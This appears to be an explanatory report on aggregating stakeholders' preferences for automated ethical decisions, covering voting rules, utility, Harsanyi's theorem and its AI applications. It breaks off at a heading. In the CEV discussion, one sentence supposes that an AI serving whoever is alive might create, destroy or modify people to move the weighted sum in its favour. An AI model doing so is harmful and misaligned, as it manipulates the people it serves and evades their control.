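# Aggregating stakeholders' preferences for automated ethical decisions: multi-profile rules and Harsanyi's utilitarianism

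## Preference profiles and the rules that aggregate them

Preference aggregation means turning the preferences of several people into a single decision for the group. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study it under the name of social choice theory, mostly for elections and public policy. Computer scientists have taken it up because automated systems now face similar decisions. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, describe an autonomous vehicle whose brakes fail. It can swerve into a wall, killing its passengers, or stay on course and kill two pedestrians crossing the street. There is no time to hold a vote, so the designer has to settle beforehand how the vehicle will decide, and the people the designer might consult disagree. The same problem arises with less time pressure in kidney exchange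 programmes, where software sets priorities among patients.

A designer who wants to respect those people's views needs an aggregation rule, which takes their preferences as input and returns a decision. Here, a stakeholder is a person whose preferences the rule takes as input. For the vehicle, the stakeholders may be members of the public who answered a survey about such accidents. A pedestrian whose preferences nobody asked for is not a stakeholder, however much the decision could harm her.

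Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, warn that a system that only aggregates preferences may reach outcomes that breach ethical principles or safety constraints. They propose, in part, encoding some principles as hard constraints, which rule out certain actions whatever the stakeholders want. An aggregation rule must then choose among the remaining actions, and that choice is usually still contested.

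### Options, menus and profiles

An option is anything the system could do, or any outcome it could bring about. X is the set of all options that could ever come up, and the menu, S, is the set of those available in a given case. The vehicle's menu is to swerve or to stay on course, while X includes every accident the vehicle might ever meet. Fioravanti and colleagues point out that X can be infinite, for instance if the age of the people at risk is treated as a continuous quantity.

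Greene and colleagues observe that elections usually have many voters and few candidates, whereas in automated systems the options can far outnumber the people consulted. Options are also often combinations of features (how many people, how old, on which side of the road), so preferences about one feature may depend on another. No stakeholder can rank all of X by hand, so designers tend to ask for a limited number of comparisons and fit a model to the answers. One such model is a permutation process, which gives a probability distribution over rankings for every finite set of options.

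Each stakeholder i, from 1 to n, has a preference ordering, and x ≻ᵢ y means that i prefers x to y. Orderings are complete, meaning that i can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if i prefers x to y and y to z, then i prefers x to z. A preference profile lists one ordering, or one utility function, for each stakeholder. An aggregation rule F maps each profile to a verdict.

Defining an aggregation rule as a function allows many possible rules, even for small groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a way to count them. If two people each vote for one of two options, there are four possible profiles, and the verdict for each can be either option or a tie, which makes 3⁴ = 81 rules. With three people there are eight profiles and 3⁸ = 6,561 rules, including one that always follows the first person's vote and one that always picks the option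 the majority rejects. Theorists narrow the list by stating axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable rule should meet, and working out which rules satisfy them.

### Lotteries and utility

A ranking shows the order of a person's preferences but not how strongly they hold them. Strength is usually measured through preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Lotteries also matter because a system seldom knows exactly what its action will lead to. Swerving, for example, may mean a 70% chance that the passengers die and a 30% chance that they survive.

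Suppose a hospital's scheduling software can offer a patient an operation this week, in a month or in a year, and she prefers them in that order. We can measure how much she values the middle option by offering her a choice between the operation in a month for certain and a gamble that gives her the operation this week with probability p and in a year otherwise. She takes the certain month at p = 0.5, gambles at p = 0.9 and is indifferent at p = 0.8. If we set the utility of a year's wait at 0 and of this week at 1, the month must have utility 0.8, since the gamble she finds equally good is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0. A second patient with the same ranking might be indifferent at p = 0.3, and his utility for the month would be 0.3.

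The number also predicts how the first patient will choose between gambles she hasn't yet been offered. A coin toss between this week and next year has expected utility 0.5; a lottery with a 70% chance of the month and a 30% chance of the year has 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so she should prefer the second. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a function of this kind exists for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must be continuous, meaning that for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. And they must satisfy independence: if she prefers lottery L to lottery M, she also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero. The function is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility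 function, or vNM utility.

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Multiplying the patient's utilities by 100 and adding 10 changes the values of the three options from 0, 0.8 and 1 to 10, 90 and 110, but every prediction about her choices stays the same. In general, a·u + b represents the same preferences as u for any number b and any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The ratios between differences also stay the same, so the month still lies four fifths of the way from the worst option to the best.

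### Comparing one person's utility with another's

A rule can work with rankings alone, with utilities on separate scales, or with utilities on a scale that all stakeholders share. The gambles yield utilities on separate scales, which allow comparisons among the patient's own gains but not between the patient's gains and anyone else's. This is a serious problem for a rule that adds utilities. Suppose Ana's utility is 1 for x and 0 for y, while Ben's is 0 for x and 0.6 for y. The totals are 1 for x and 0.6 for y, so x wins. Doubling all of Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences, but it raises y's total to 1.2, so y wins.

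The sum therefore makes sense only if someone can say how large Ben's unit is next to Ana's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two kinds of comparison here:

- A unit comparison sets one person's gain against another's, as in "Ben's gain from moving from x to y is 0.6 times Ana's loss".
- A level comparison sets one person's position against another's, as in "Ana under x is at least as well off as Ben under y".

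Adding up utilities requires only unit comparisons. If moving Ben's zero point raises all his utilities by 50, both totals rise by 50 and the ranking doesn't change. Maximin, which ranks options by how well the worst-off person does, requires level comparisons. With the original numbers, the worst-off person has a utility of 0 under either option, so maximin ranks the options equally. After Ben's utilities rise by 50, Ana is worst off under both options, and maximin ranks x higher.

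Scholars have long disputed whether such comparisons mean anything. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 impossibility theorem set the agenda for the modern field, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) starts from a more concrete remark that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made in 1957. They wrote that there seems to be no "outside thing" that both people can measure to find out how their units relate. Two rulers with unlabelled markings, by contrast, can be compared by measuring the same table with both.

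Caradonna and Raines offer a test for when a planner may justifiably treat different people's utility differences as lying on one scale. They do not claim to measure anyone's felt happiness. In their simplest case, each person's utility is the amount of some good the person holds, plus a term that depends on other things. Giving anyone another t units of the good then raises that person's utility by exactly t, so the good acts as a common unit. They then replace the physical good with abstract transfers that play the same role. The method requires a further unit to be worth the same to a person however much she already has, which is a strong assumption for money. Some profiles also allow several different common units, and the corresponding utility sums will generally rank the options differently, so a planner still has to choose a unit on economic or moral grounds.

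A cruder method is to treat everyone's best options as equally good and everyone's worst options as equally bad. This yields definite numbers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes an objection about costly tastes. It is not obviously fair to count someone content with cheap food as exactly as well off as someone whom only caviar satisfies. Putting people's preferences on a common scale seems to require a judgement that the preferences themselves do not contain.

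### What a rule returns

The verdict may be a ranking of all the options. A vehicle doesn't need a full ranking, but one is useful where the first choice can fall through, as when a patient turns down the kidney assigned to her. A rule may also return only a set of winners, with more than one if there is a tie. Any ranking with a top identifies the winners, but they generally don't determine the rest of the ranking. The remaining possibility is a lottery over the options. A hospital with one organ and two patients with equal claims might toss a coin, and some rules assign probabilities from the outset instead of using chance only to break ties.

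Three rules that need only rankings recur in this report. Plurality chooses the option that the most stakeholders rank first. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ranking. With m options on the menu, an option gets m − 1 points from each stakeholder who ranks it first, m − 2 from each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0 for last place. In symbols, the Borda score of x is the sum over all stakeholders i of the number of options y with x ≻ᵢ y. Some authors award m points down to 1, which adds the same amount to every option's total and doesn't change the order. Pairwise majority compares options two at a time. Option x beats y if more stakeholders prefer x to y than prefer y to x. An option that beats every other is the Condorcet winner, named after Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet.

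An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters and four candidates, here w, x, y and z.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | w, x, y, z |
| 5 | w, y, x, z |
| 7 | x, z, y, w |
| 6 | y, x, z, w |

The three rules produce different winners from the same rankings. Plurality selects w, which has 8 first places against 7 for x and 6 for y, although 13 of the 21 voters rank w last. The Borda scores are 24 for w, 44 for x, 38 for y and 20 for z, so x wins. The Condorcet winner is y, which beats w by 13 votes to 8, x by 11 to 10 and z by 14 to 7.

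Another problem with pairwise majority, which Condorcet discovered, is that it can produce a cycle. If a third of the stakeholders rank x, y, z in that order, another third y, z, x and the rest z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. These majorities give no ranking and no winner, so a system that relies on them needs another rule for such cases.

### Pareto, anonymity and neutrality

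The Pareto principle is the least contentious of the usual axioms. It requires the rule to rank x above y if every stakeholder prefers x to y. In symbols, if x ≻ᵢ y for all i, then x ≻ y, where ≻ without a subscript is the ranking that the rule returns. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adopts a stronger version that also covers indifference. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, the rule must rank x at least as high as y, and strictly higher if at least one person strictly prefers x. In the example with 21 voters, everyone prefers x to z, so z cannot be ranked first. Plurality violates even the weaker version when every stakeholder prefers one option to another but nobody ranks either first, because both options score zero and tie.

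Anonymity requires that the verdict not depend on who holds which preferences. If we form the profile R′ by reassigning the orderings in R among the same people, then F(R′) = F(R). Dictatorship violates anonymity, as does any scheme of unequal voting weights, including one that gives the vehicle's owner two votes because she paid for it.

Neutrality is the same requirement applied to options. Let π be a relabelling of the options, and let πR be the profile in which every stakeholder's ordering has been relabelled accordingly. Then F(πR) must equal πF(R), so if x and y swap places in everyone's preferences, they also swap places in the verdict. A rule that keeps a vehicle in its lane unless two thirds of the stakeholders want it to swerve violates neutrality, because it favours one option as the default. Such a default can be defensible, and criminal courts use a similar one when they presume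 innocence.

Anonymity and neutrality together force a tie when two stakeholders rank two options in opposite order. If the stakeholders swap preferences, anonymity requires the verdict to stay the same. But this swap changes the profile exactly as swapping the options would, so neutrality requires the verdict to reverse. Only a tie meets both requirements. A committee can keep deliberating after a tie, but the vehicle has to act, so its designer must either break the tie at random or give up one of the two axioms by building in a favoured person or a default action.

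Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every profile, is anonymous and neutral, and is positively responsive, meaning that a vote shifted towards an option never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour. For three people, only one of the 6,561 rules meets these conditions. With more than two options, one extension of May's theorem singles out pairwise majority and another singles out plurality, and these rules disagreed in the 21-voter example above.

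### One profile or many

The Pareto principle requires a verdict to respect unanimity, which can be checked by looking at one profile and the verdict for it. Anonymity requires the verdicts for two profiles to match, so checking it involves comparing them. Theorists call a result single-profile if it concerns one fixed profile and has no condition that links it to others. Following Peitler and Schlag, we call a result multi-profile if at least one of its axioms relates the verdicts across different profiles, and a multi-profile rule is an aggregation rule with such an axiom.

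Harsanyi's theorem, a single-profile result, implies that a planner who obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and respects unanimity must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose a planner gives two stakeholders' utilities equal weight on Monday. On Tuesday the stakeholders have swapped preferences, and she gives the second five times the weight of the first. Each day's ranking is a weighted sum with positive weights and satisfies every single-profile condition. Only a condition that relates the two profiles can rule out her change of weights. An automated system is in a similar position, but it may meet a new profile with every case, and its designer has to write the rule before seeing any of them.

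A multi-profile rule can be utilitarian. The utilitarian sum, Σᵢ uᵢ(x), works as a rule for every profile, provided that the utilities are on a common scale. Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and add axioms across profiles to pin down the weights, and both of their resulting rules still add up utilities. Maximin uses utilities but does not sum them, and the voting rules do not use utilities at all. All of these are multi-profile rules, but they differ in the information they use and the axioms they satisfy.

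### Three stakeholders and three options

The following profile will serve as the running example. The menu contains A, B and C, and the numbers are vNM utilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Stakeholders 1 and 2 both rank A above B above C, and stakeholder 3 ranks them in reverse. If we read the middle column as attitudes to gambles, stakeholder 1 would give up B only for a gamble with a better than 90% chance of A (and C otherwise), while stakeholder 3 finds B exactly as good as a coin toss between C and A. The Pareto principle cannot rank any two of the options, because stakeholder 3 disagrees with the other two about every pair.

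Under plurality A wins, with two first places against one for C and none for B. A also wins under the Borda count. It collects 2 points each from stakeholders 1 and 2 and nothing from stakeholder 3, for a total of 4; B is everyone's second choice and gets 3; C gets 2. The plain sum of utilities comes out differently:

- A: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2
- B: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.2
- C: 0 + 0 + 1 = 1

So B wins, although nobody ranks it first. The Borda count treats each step in a ranking as one point, whoever the stakeholder is. In a move from A to B, stakeholders 1 and 2 therefore lose one point each and stakeholder 3 gains one. In utilities, they lose 0.1 and 0.2, and stakeholder 3 gains 0.5. Weighing that gain of 0.5 against the combined loss of 0.3 requires comparing units of utility between people, which the gambles alone do not justify. A designer who thinks such comparisons are meaningless cannot use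 the figure of 2.2. A designer who accepts them still has to explain why these three scales, each running from 0 to 1, are the right ones to add.

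## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It shows that a planner who is rational under risk and respects unanimity must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, but it does not determine how large each person's weight should be.

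### The premises and the conclusion

The theorem concerns n stakeholders and a planner, meaning whoever or whatever ranks the lotteries for them. It has three premises:

1. Each stakeholder's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a vNM utility function uᵢ represents them.
2. The planner's preferences over the same lotteries also satisfy the axioms, so a vNM utility function W represents them.
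3. Pareto indifference holds: if every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

It follows that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery L,

W(L) = a₁u₁(L) + a₂u₂(L) + … + aₙuₙ(L) + b,

where uᵢ(L) is stakeholder i's expected utility from L. The constant b makes no difference to the ranking, so once the stakeholders' utilities are known, only the weights are left to settle.

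Pareto indifference is too weak to rule out negative weights. A planner with a single stakeholder could reverse all of the stakeholder's preferences and still be indifferent whenever the stakeholder is, which gives the stakeholder a weight of −1. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out which conditions exclude negative weights. If the planner must rank x at least as high as y whenever every stakeholder finds x at least as good, the formula holds with non-negative weights. Under the strong Pareto principle, which Peitler and Schlag adopt, it holds with positive weights.

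The weights are unique only if the stakeholders' preferences vary enough. If for each stakeholder there are two lotteries between which she has a preference and everyone else is indifferent, the planner's ranking determines the weights up to a common multiple, which reflects the arbitrary unit of W. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) state an equivalent condition on the utility functions: none of them equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. They also show that when this condition fails, a ranking that satisfies the strong Pareto principle can be correctly described with a negative weight. For example, if a third stakeholder's utility is always u₁ + u₂, then the sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is the same function as 3u₁ + 3u₂ − u₃, in which the third stakeholder's weight is negative.

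### Why the planner has to add

The proof starts by replacing each lottery with its utility vector, the list of expected utilities it gives the stakeholders. In the running example, a coin toss between A and C has the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

If two lotteries have the same vector, every stakeholder is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the planner is too. The planner's utility therefore depends only on the lottery's vector, so W(L) = f(u₁(L), …, uₙ(L)) for some function f. A planner who cared about something else, such as whether an action breaks a promise, would sometimes prefer one of two lotteries with the same vector, which would violate Pareto indifference. The planner may take promises into account only to the extent that the stakeholders' preferences depend on them.

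Now take a lottery that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. Stakeholder i's expected utility from it is p·uᵢ(L) + (1 − p)·uᵢ(M), so its vector is a mixture of the vectors of L and M in the same proportions. The planner also maximises expected utility, so the planner's value for it is p·W(L) + (1 − p)·W(M). If x and y are the vectors of L and M, then

f(px + (1 − p)y) = p·f(x) + (1 − p)·f(y).

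In words, f preserves mixtures. Its value at any weighted average of two vectors is the same weighted average of its values at those vectors.

A function of this kind has to be linear, apart from a constant. To see why with two stakeholders, choose the zeros of all three utility functions so that some outcome gives both stakeholders 0 and has value 0 for the planner. Let a₁ be the planner's value for an outcome with vector (1, 0), where only the first stakeholder gains, and a₂ the value for (0, 1). Then compare two coin tosses:

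- Toss 1 leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the stakeholders gain together or not at all.
- Toss 2 leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), so exactly one of them gains.

Both tosses have the vector (½, ½), so the planner must value them equally. Toss 1 is worth ½f(1, 1), and toss 2 is worth ½a₁ + ½a₂. Therefore f(1, 1) = a₁ + a₂. The same reasoning works for other amounts. A gamble that yields (1, 0) with probability x₁ and (0, 0) otherwise has the vector (x₁, 0), so f(x₁, 0) = a₁x₁. Likewise f(0, x₂) = a₂x₂, and another pair of coin tosses gives f(x₁, x₂) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. Restoring the original zeros adds the constant b.

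*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this step with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so neither has a reason to prefer one lottery to the other. An egalitarian might prefer the first, because it never leaves one person better off than the other. Under Pareto indifference, the planner cannot have that preference, which is how the theorem excludes a separate concern for equality.

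The coin-toss argument assumes that one stakeholder's gain can occur with or without the other's. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption without stating it. The philosopher Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit in 1992. The theorem doesn't need this assumption because, as Mongin (1994) explains in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, every mixture-preserving function on a convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members) is linear plus a constant.

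Peitler and Schlag prove the theorem without the assumption in a different way, using a table of each stakeholder's utility for each option. In their example, every stakeholder's utility for option d equals her utility for a plus her utility for b minus her utility for c. Every stakeholder is therefore indifferent between a coin toss over a and b and a coin toss over c and d. The planner must be indifferent too, so the same formula gives the planner's utility for d. Peitler and Schlag remove such dependent options one at a time. For the options that remain, the stakeholders' utilities are varied enough that any utility function for the planner is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant.

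### The weights in the running example

If stakeholders 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1 and stakeholder 3 has a weight of w, the totals are 2 for A, 1.7 + 0.5w for B and w for C.

| w | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.95 | 0.5 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 3 | B |
| 4 | 2 | 3.7 | 4 | C |

A wins if w is below 0.6, B wins if w is between 0.6 and 3.4, and C wins if w is above 3.4. All of these planners satisfy every premise of the theorem, including the strong Pareto principle, so any of the three options can win until w is specified.

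Fixing w requires deciding both how large stakeholder 3's unit of utility is compared with the others' and how much her interests should count. The value of w doesn't show how much each judgment contributes, because doubling her utilities and halving her weight leaves every total unchanged. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which deals with engineering systems that control many agents, accordingly describes interpersonal comparisons as entering Harsanyi's formula through the weights. Harsanyi accepted that the facts might not support such comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that he still held that a rational and impartial person must act as if she were making them.

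An observer also cannot always recover the weights from the planner's choices. The example has only three options, so the three utility functions are not independent, and u₃ = 1 + 3u₁ − 4u₂. Weights of 1.3, 0.6 and 0.9 therefore rank all lotteries the same way as weights of 1, 1 and 1. Someone who inspected a system built with the first set might conclude that it counted stakeholder 2 less than half as much as stakeholder 1, although it would make the same choices as a system with equal weights.

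Harsanyi had another argument for utilitarianism, the impartial observer theorem of 1953, which does supply equal weights. It imagines an observer who has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, with that person's tastes, and must choose between prospects. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks prospects by the average of the utilities she would have in the different places, so her equal chances provide the equal weights. She has to make the interpersonal comparisons herself, by judging what it would be like to be Ann with an apple or Bob with a strawberry. The aggregation theorem involves no such thought experiment, and Mongin calls it "a very unfortunate confusion" to treat the two theorems as one. He also quotes Harsanyi's view that the aggregation theorem gives less insight into morality but rests on "much weaker – almost trivial – philosophical assumptions".

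### The theorem as an argument about AI

Suppose an automated system acts for several people whose preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms. If the system does not rank lotteries by a weighted sum of these people's utilities, then either it does not maximise expected utility or it violates Pareto indifference. If the strong Pareto principle replaces Pareto indifference, the designer must choose between expected utility and deference to unanimous preferences.

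In the running example, the conflict arises if a system adopts the plurality ranking, A, C, B, and also maximises expected utility. Since it ranks both A and C above B, it must prefer any lottery over A and C to B, including one that gives A with probability 0.65 and C with probability 0.35. Yet all three stakeholders prefer B to that lottery, with expected utilities of 0.9 to 0.65, 0.8 to 0.65 and 0.5 to 0.35. The Borda ranking, A, B, C, avoids this conflict because a weighted sum with w below 0.6 produces it.

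The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The post argues that adding up normalised utilities is the obvious way to combine people's preferences, and that any alternative may lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. It also argues that, for the same reason, adding a term for equality to the AI's utility function risks a choice that humanity unanimously rejects.

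The post replaces Pareto indifference with two assumptions: that the AI prefers x to y whenever everyone does, and that everyone ranks at least one pair of options the same way. Given the vNM axioms, these imply Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between x and y, and everyone prefers c to d. If we mix a small chance of c into x and the same chance of d into y, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must prefer it too, however small the chance. By continuity, the AI cannot strictly prefer y to x. By the same argument with x and y swapped, it cannot strictly prefer x to y either, so it is indifferent. The running example satisfies the second assumption because all three stakeholders prefer B to the lottery over A and C.

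One commenter asked how likely such a unanimously bad choice was, and how much harm it would do. The author conceded that an AI might never face one but didn't want to rely on that. A special rule, "if an option is best for everyone, choose it", would avoid the bad choice, but according to the author, an AI with this exception alone would no longer satisfy the vNM axioms. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a planner who approximately satisfies the Pareto condition must still approximately follow a weighted sum. A substantially different rule therefore requires larger violations of unanimity, or a planner who does not maximise expected utility.

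Another commenter objected to the expected-utility premise with an example in which one agent gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if 90% becomes staples. Without an AI they fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. A fair coin toss gives each a 50% chance, so both would accept an AI that tossed one. An AI that chose paperclips without a toss would leave the staples agent worse off than the fight. An AI that must make neither agent worse off therefore has to prefer the coin toss to either certain outcome. No expected-utility maximiser can do this, because it never values a coin toss between two outcomes more than the better of the two. To get round this, commenters discussed tossing the coin first and then building an AI that serves the winner, but the objector replied that such an AI would not embody the two agents' joint preferences.

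In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) derive the weighted sum without assuming that the planner satisfies the vNM axioms. They consider several principals who build a machine to act for them and agree on its policy in advance. With two principals, each policy gives a pair of expected utilities. Because the principals can randomise between policies, the attainable pairs form a convex polygon. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other, its pair lies on the polygon's outer edge, so the policy maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities, with non-negative weights. Choosing the weights thus amounts to choosing a point on that edge, and the principals have conflicting interests in the choice.

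If the principals also share the same prior beliefs about what each policy will lead to, the machine can maximise one fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell show that this result does not extend to principals with different beliefs. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem tacitly assumes everyone agrees on "objective" probabilities. The paper applies the theorem both to agents with several principals and to one person's competing interests, so this assumption may be easier to defend in some applications than in others.

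*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the technical case for preference aggregation in AI alignment to Critch and Russell and to a 2018 piece by Abram Demski. The paper presents unanimity as a minimal requirement of rational social choice, derives the weighted sum, and then criticises preference aggregation on practical, political and foundational grounds. Accepting the derivation settles only the form of the AI's utility function, which in the running example is compatible with choosing A, B or C.

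The forum post's argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, a premise its author made explicit only after a reader objected. If the AI instead served whoever happened to be alive, people (and possibly the AI) would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to move the weighted sum in their favour.

Each premise, including those that Harsanyi left tacit, has its critics:

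- **The stakeholders satisfy the vNM axioms.** Actual people often don't, so a designer may have to construct suitable preferences for them before the theorem applies.
- **The planner satisfies the vNM axioms.** The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a planner may reasonably prefer tossing a coin between two people to favouring either of them outright.
- **The Pareto condition applies to lotteries.** Some critics accept unanimity about final outcomes but reject it for gambles, because a gamble that looks good to everyone beforehand may be certain to leave someone badly off.
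- **Everyone uses the same probabilities.** People disagree about the facts, and a fixed weighted sum may then prevent an agreement that all of them would welcome.
- **The profile is fixed.** The economist Amartya Sen objected that the weights may depend on the particular utilities being added, whereas classical utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight whatever their preferences.
- **Utility measures welfare.** The theorem doesn't need this premise but a utilitarian reading of it does, and Sen argued that numbers derived from choices between gambles need not measure how well off anyone is.

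## Whether the theorem is about welfare

According to utilitarianism, the best option is the one with the greatest total welfare, or well-being. Harsanyi's formula adds up vNM utilities, which describe how people rank gambles. From the 1970s on, Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi had not connected these utilities to welfare. The economist John Weymark later worked out the criticism in detail. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calls it the dominant view in the literature but rejects it.

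### Utility and welfare can come apart

Suppose we could measure Ann's and Bob's welfare directly, in units that mean the same for both. Both are cautious and rank gambles by the expected square root of their welfare, so √w is a vNM utility function for each of them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this function to compare two outcomes. In the first, Ann and Bob each have 5 units of welfare. In the second, one has 10 and the other has none. Total welfare is 10 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the utilities add up to 2√5 ≈ 4.47 in the first outcome and √10 ≈ 3.16 in the second, so a planner who adds them with equal weights prefers the first.

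This planner satisfies every premise of Harsanyi's theorem but is a prioritarian rather than a utilitarian. She gives a gain in welfare more weight when it goes to someone worse off. Sen concluded that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity".

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the argument needs another premise, which philosophers call Bernoulli's hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. Utility is then a linear function of welfare, so adding up utilities amounts to adding up welfare. But the hypothesis implies that 5 units of welfare for certain are no better for Ann than a coin toss between 10 units and nothing. For this reason, the philosopher John Broome has called the hypothesis implausible at first sight.

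An indirect defence starts from impartiality. If two outcomes are equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of welfare, Harsanyi's other premises imply that everyone's utility depends on welfare in the same way. The right attitude to risks to one's own welfare must then be the same for everyone, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that neutrality is the natural candidate because it lies midway between caution and boldness. But they also call it incredible that the same attitude must be right for everyone, and a reader who agrees could just as well conclude that one of the premises is false.

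The theorem still has ethical content without Bernoulli's hypothesis, because it links the planner's attitude toward inequality with people's attitude toward risk. An impartial planner must give priority to the worse off if it is right for everyone to be cautious about risks to their welfare, and must be a utilitarian if it is right for them to be neutral about those risks.

### A sum or a sum of squares

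Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, raised a separate point about the addition itself. We don't have to use expected utilities to represent a person's ranking of lotteries, because any numbers will do if the lottery she prefers gets the higher number. For example, we can replace each stakeholder's expected utility u from a lottery with v = √u. Every stakeholder's ranking stays the same, because the square root rises whenever u does.

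In the running example, with equal weights, the change looks like this:

| | u for stakeholders 1, 2, 3 | Sum of u | v for stakeholders 1, 2, 3 | Sum of v² | Sum of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.95, 0.89, 0.71 | 2.2 | 2.55 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss, A or C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 1.5 | 2.12 |

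The planner's ranking is the same as before, but in the new numbers her formula is v₁² + v₂² + v₃². Adding up the v's would give a different ranking, with the coin toss above A. Both sets of numbers describe the same three people correctly, but only one makes her formula a plain sum.

The new numbers are less convenient because we can no longer find the value of a gamble by averaging. Stakeholder 1 gets 1 from A and 0 from C, but the coin toss has v ≈ 0.71 for her. Weymark argues that convenience is the only reason to prefer the old numbers. He writes that the curvature of the planner's function "depends solely on whether or not VNM representations are used".

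This argument undermines the claim that the theorem shows that the planner is adding up some quantity that people have, because one can describe the same people and the same choices using other numbers that are not simply added. It doesn't give her a reason to choose differently.

### Whether mixing singles out a scale

Broome and Mathias Risse replied that Sen and Weymark had left out part of the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described preferences using both a ranking and an operation that mixes two lotteries in given proportions. If the numbers have to reflect the mixing as well as the ranking, vNM utility seems preferable to its square root, because the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts, and square roots lack this property. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report a supporting analogy of Broome's. If a coin toss between a banana and a coconut is exactly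 as good for someone as an apple, this is like a banana and a coconut balancing two identical apples on a pair of scales. The difference in goodness between the coconut and the apple then seems equal to the difference between the apple and the banana.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had ignored this feature of the theory, but denied that it gives a normatively compelling reason to treat the vNM scale as the right one. According to an earlier version of the paper, the original criticism still applies when the description of people's preferences includes the mixing operation. With the square roots, for example, if two lotteries have the numbers a and b, an even mixture of them has the number √(½a² + ½b²). This rule is clumsier than an ordinary average, but it represents mixing just as accurately. Someone who finds the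 average more natural has a reason to write down attitudes to gambles that way, but she would need a further argument to show that equal steps on that scale are equal steps in welfare.

Weymark found that another of Broome's proposals relies on a strength-of-preference relation as well as the expected utility axioms. This relation compares changes, such as whether moving from x to y matters more to someone than moving from z to w. Such comparisons would supply a welfare scale, but a proponent must still show that it agrees with the scale from gambles. Mongin had earlier secured this agreement with an axiom. Fleurbaey and Mongin later called this question-begging, because the axiom comes too close to stating the conclusion.

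In *Lessons from economics*, Broome advises against using "utility" to mean well-being, since economists already use the word ambiguously.

### Greaves's defence of Harsanyi

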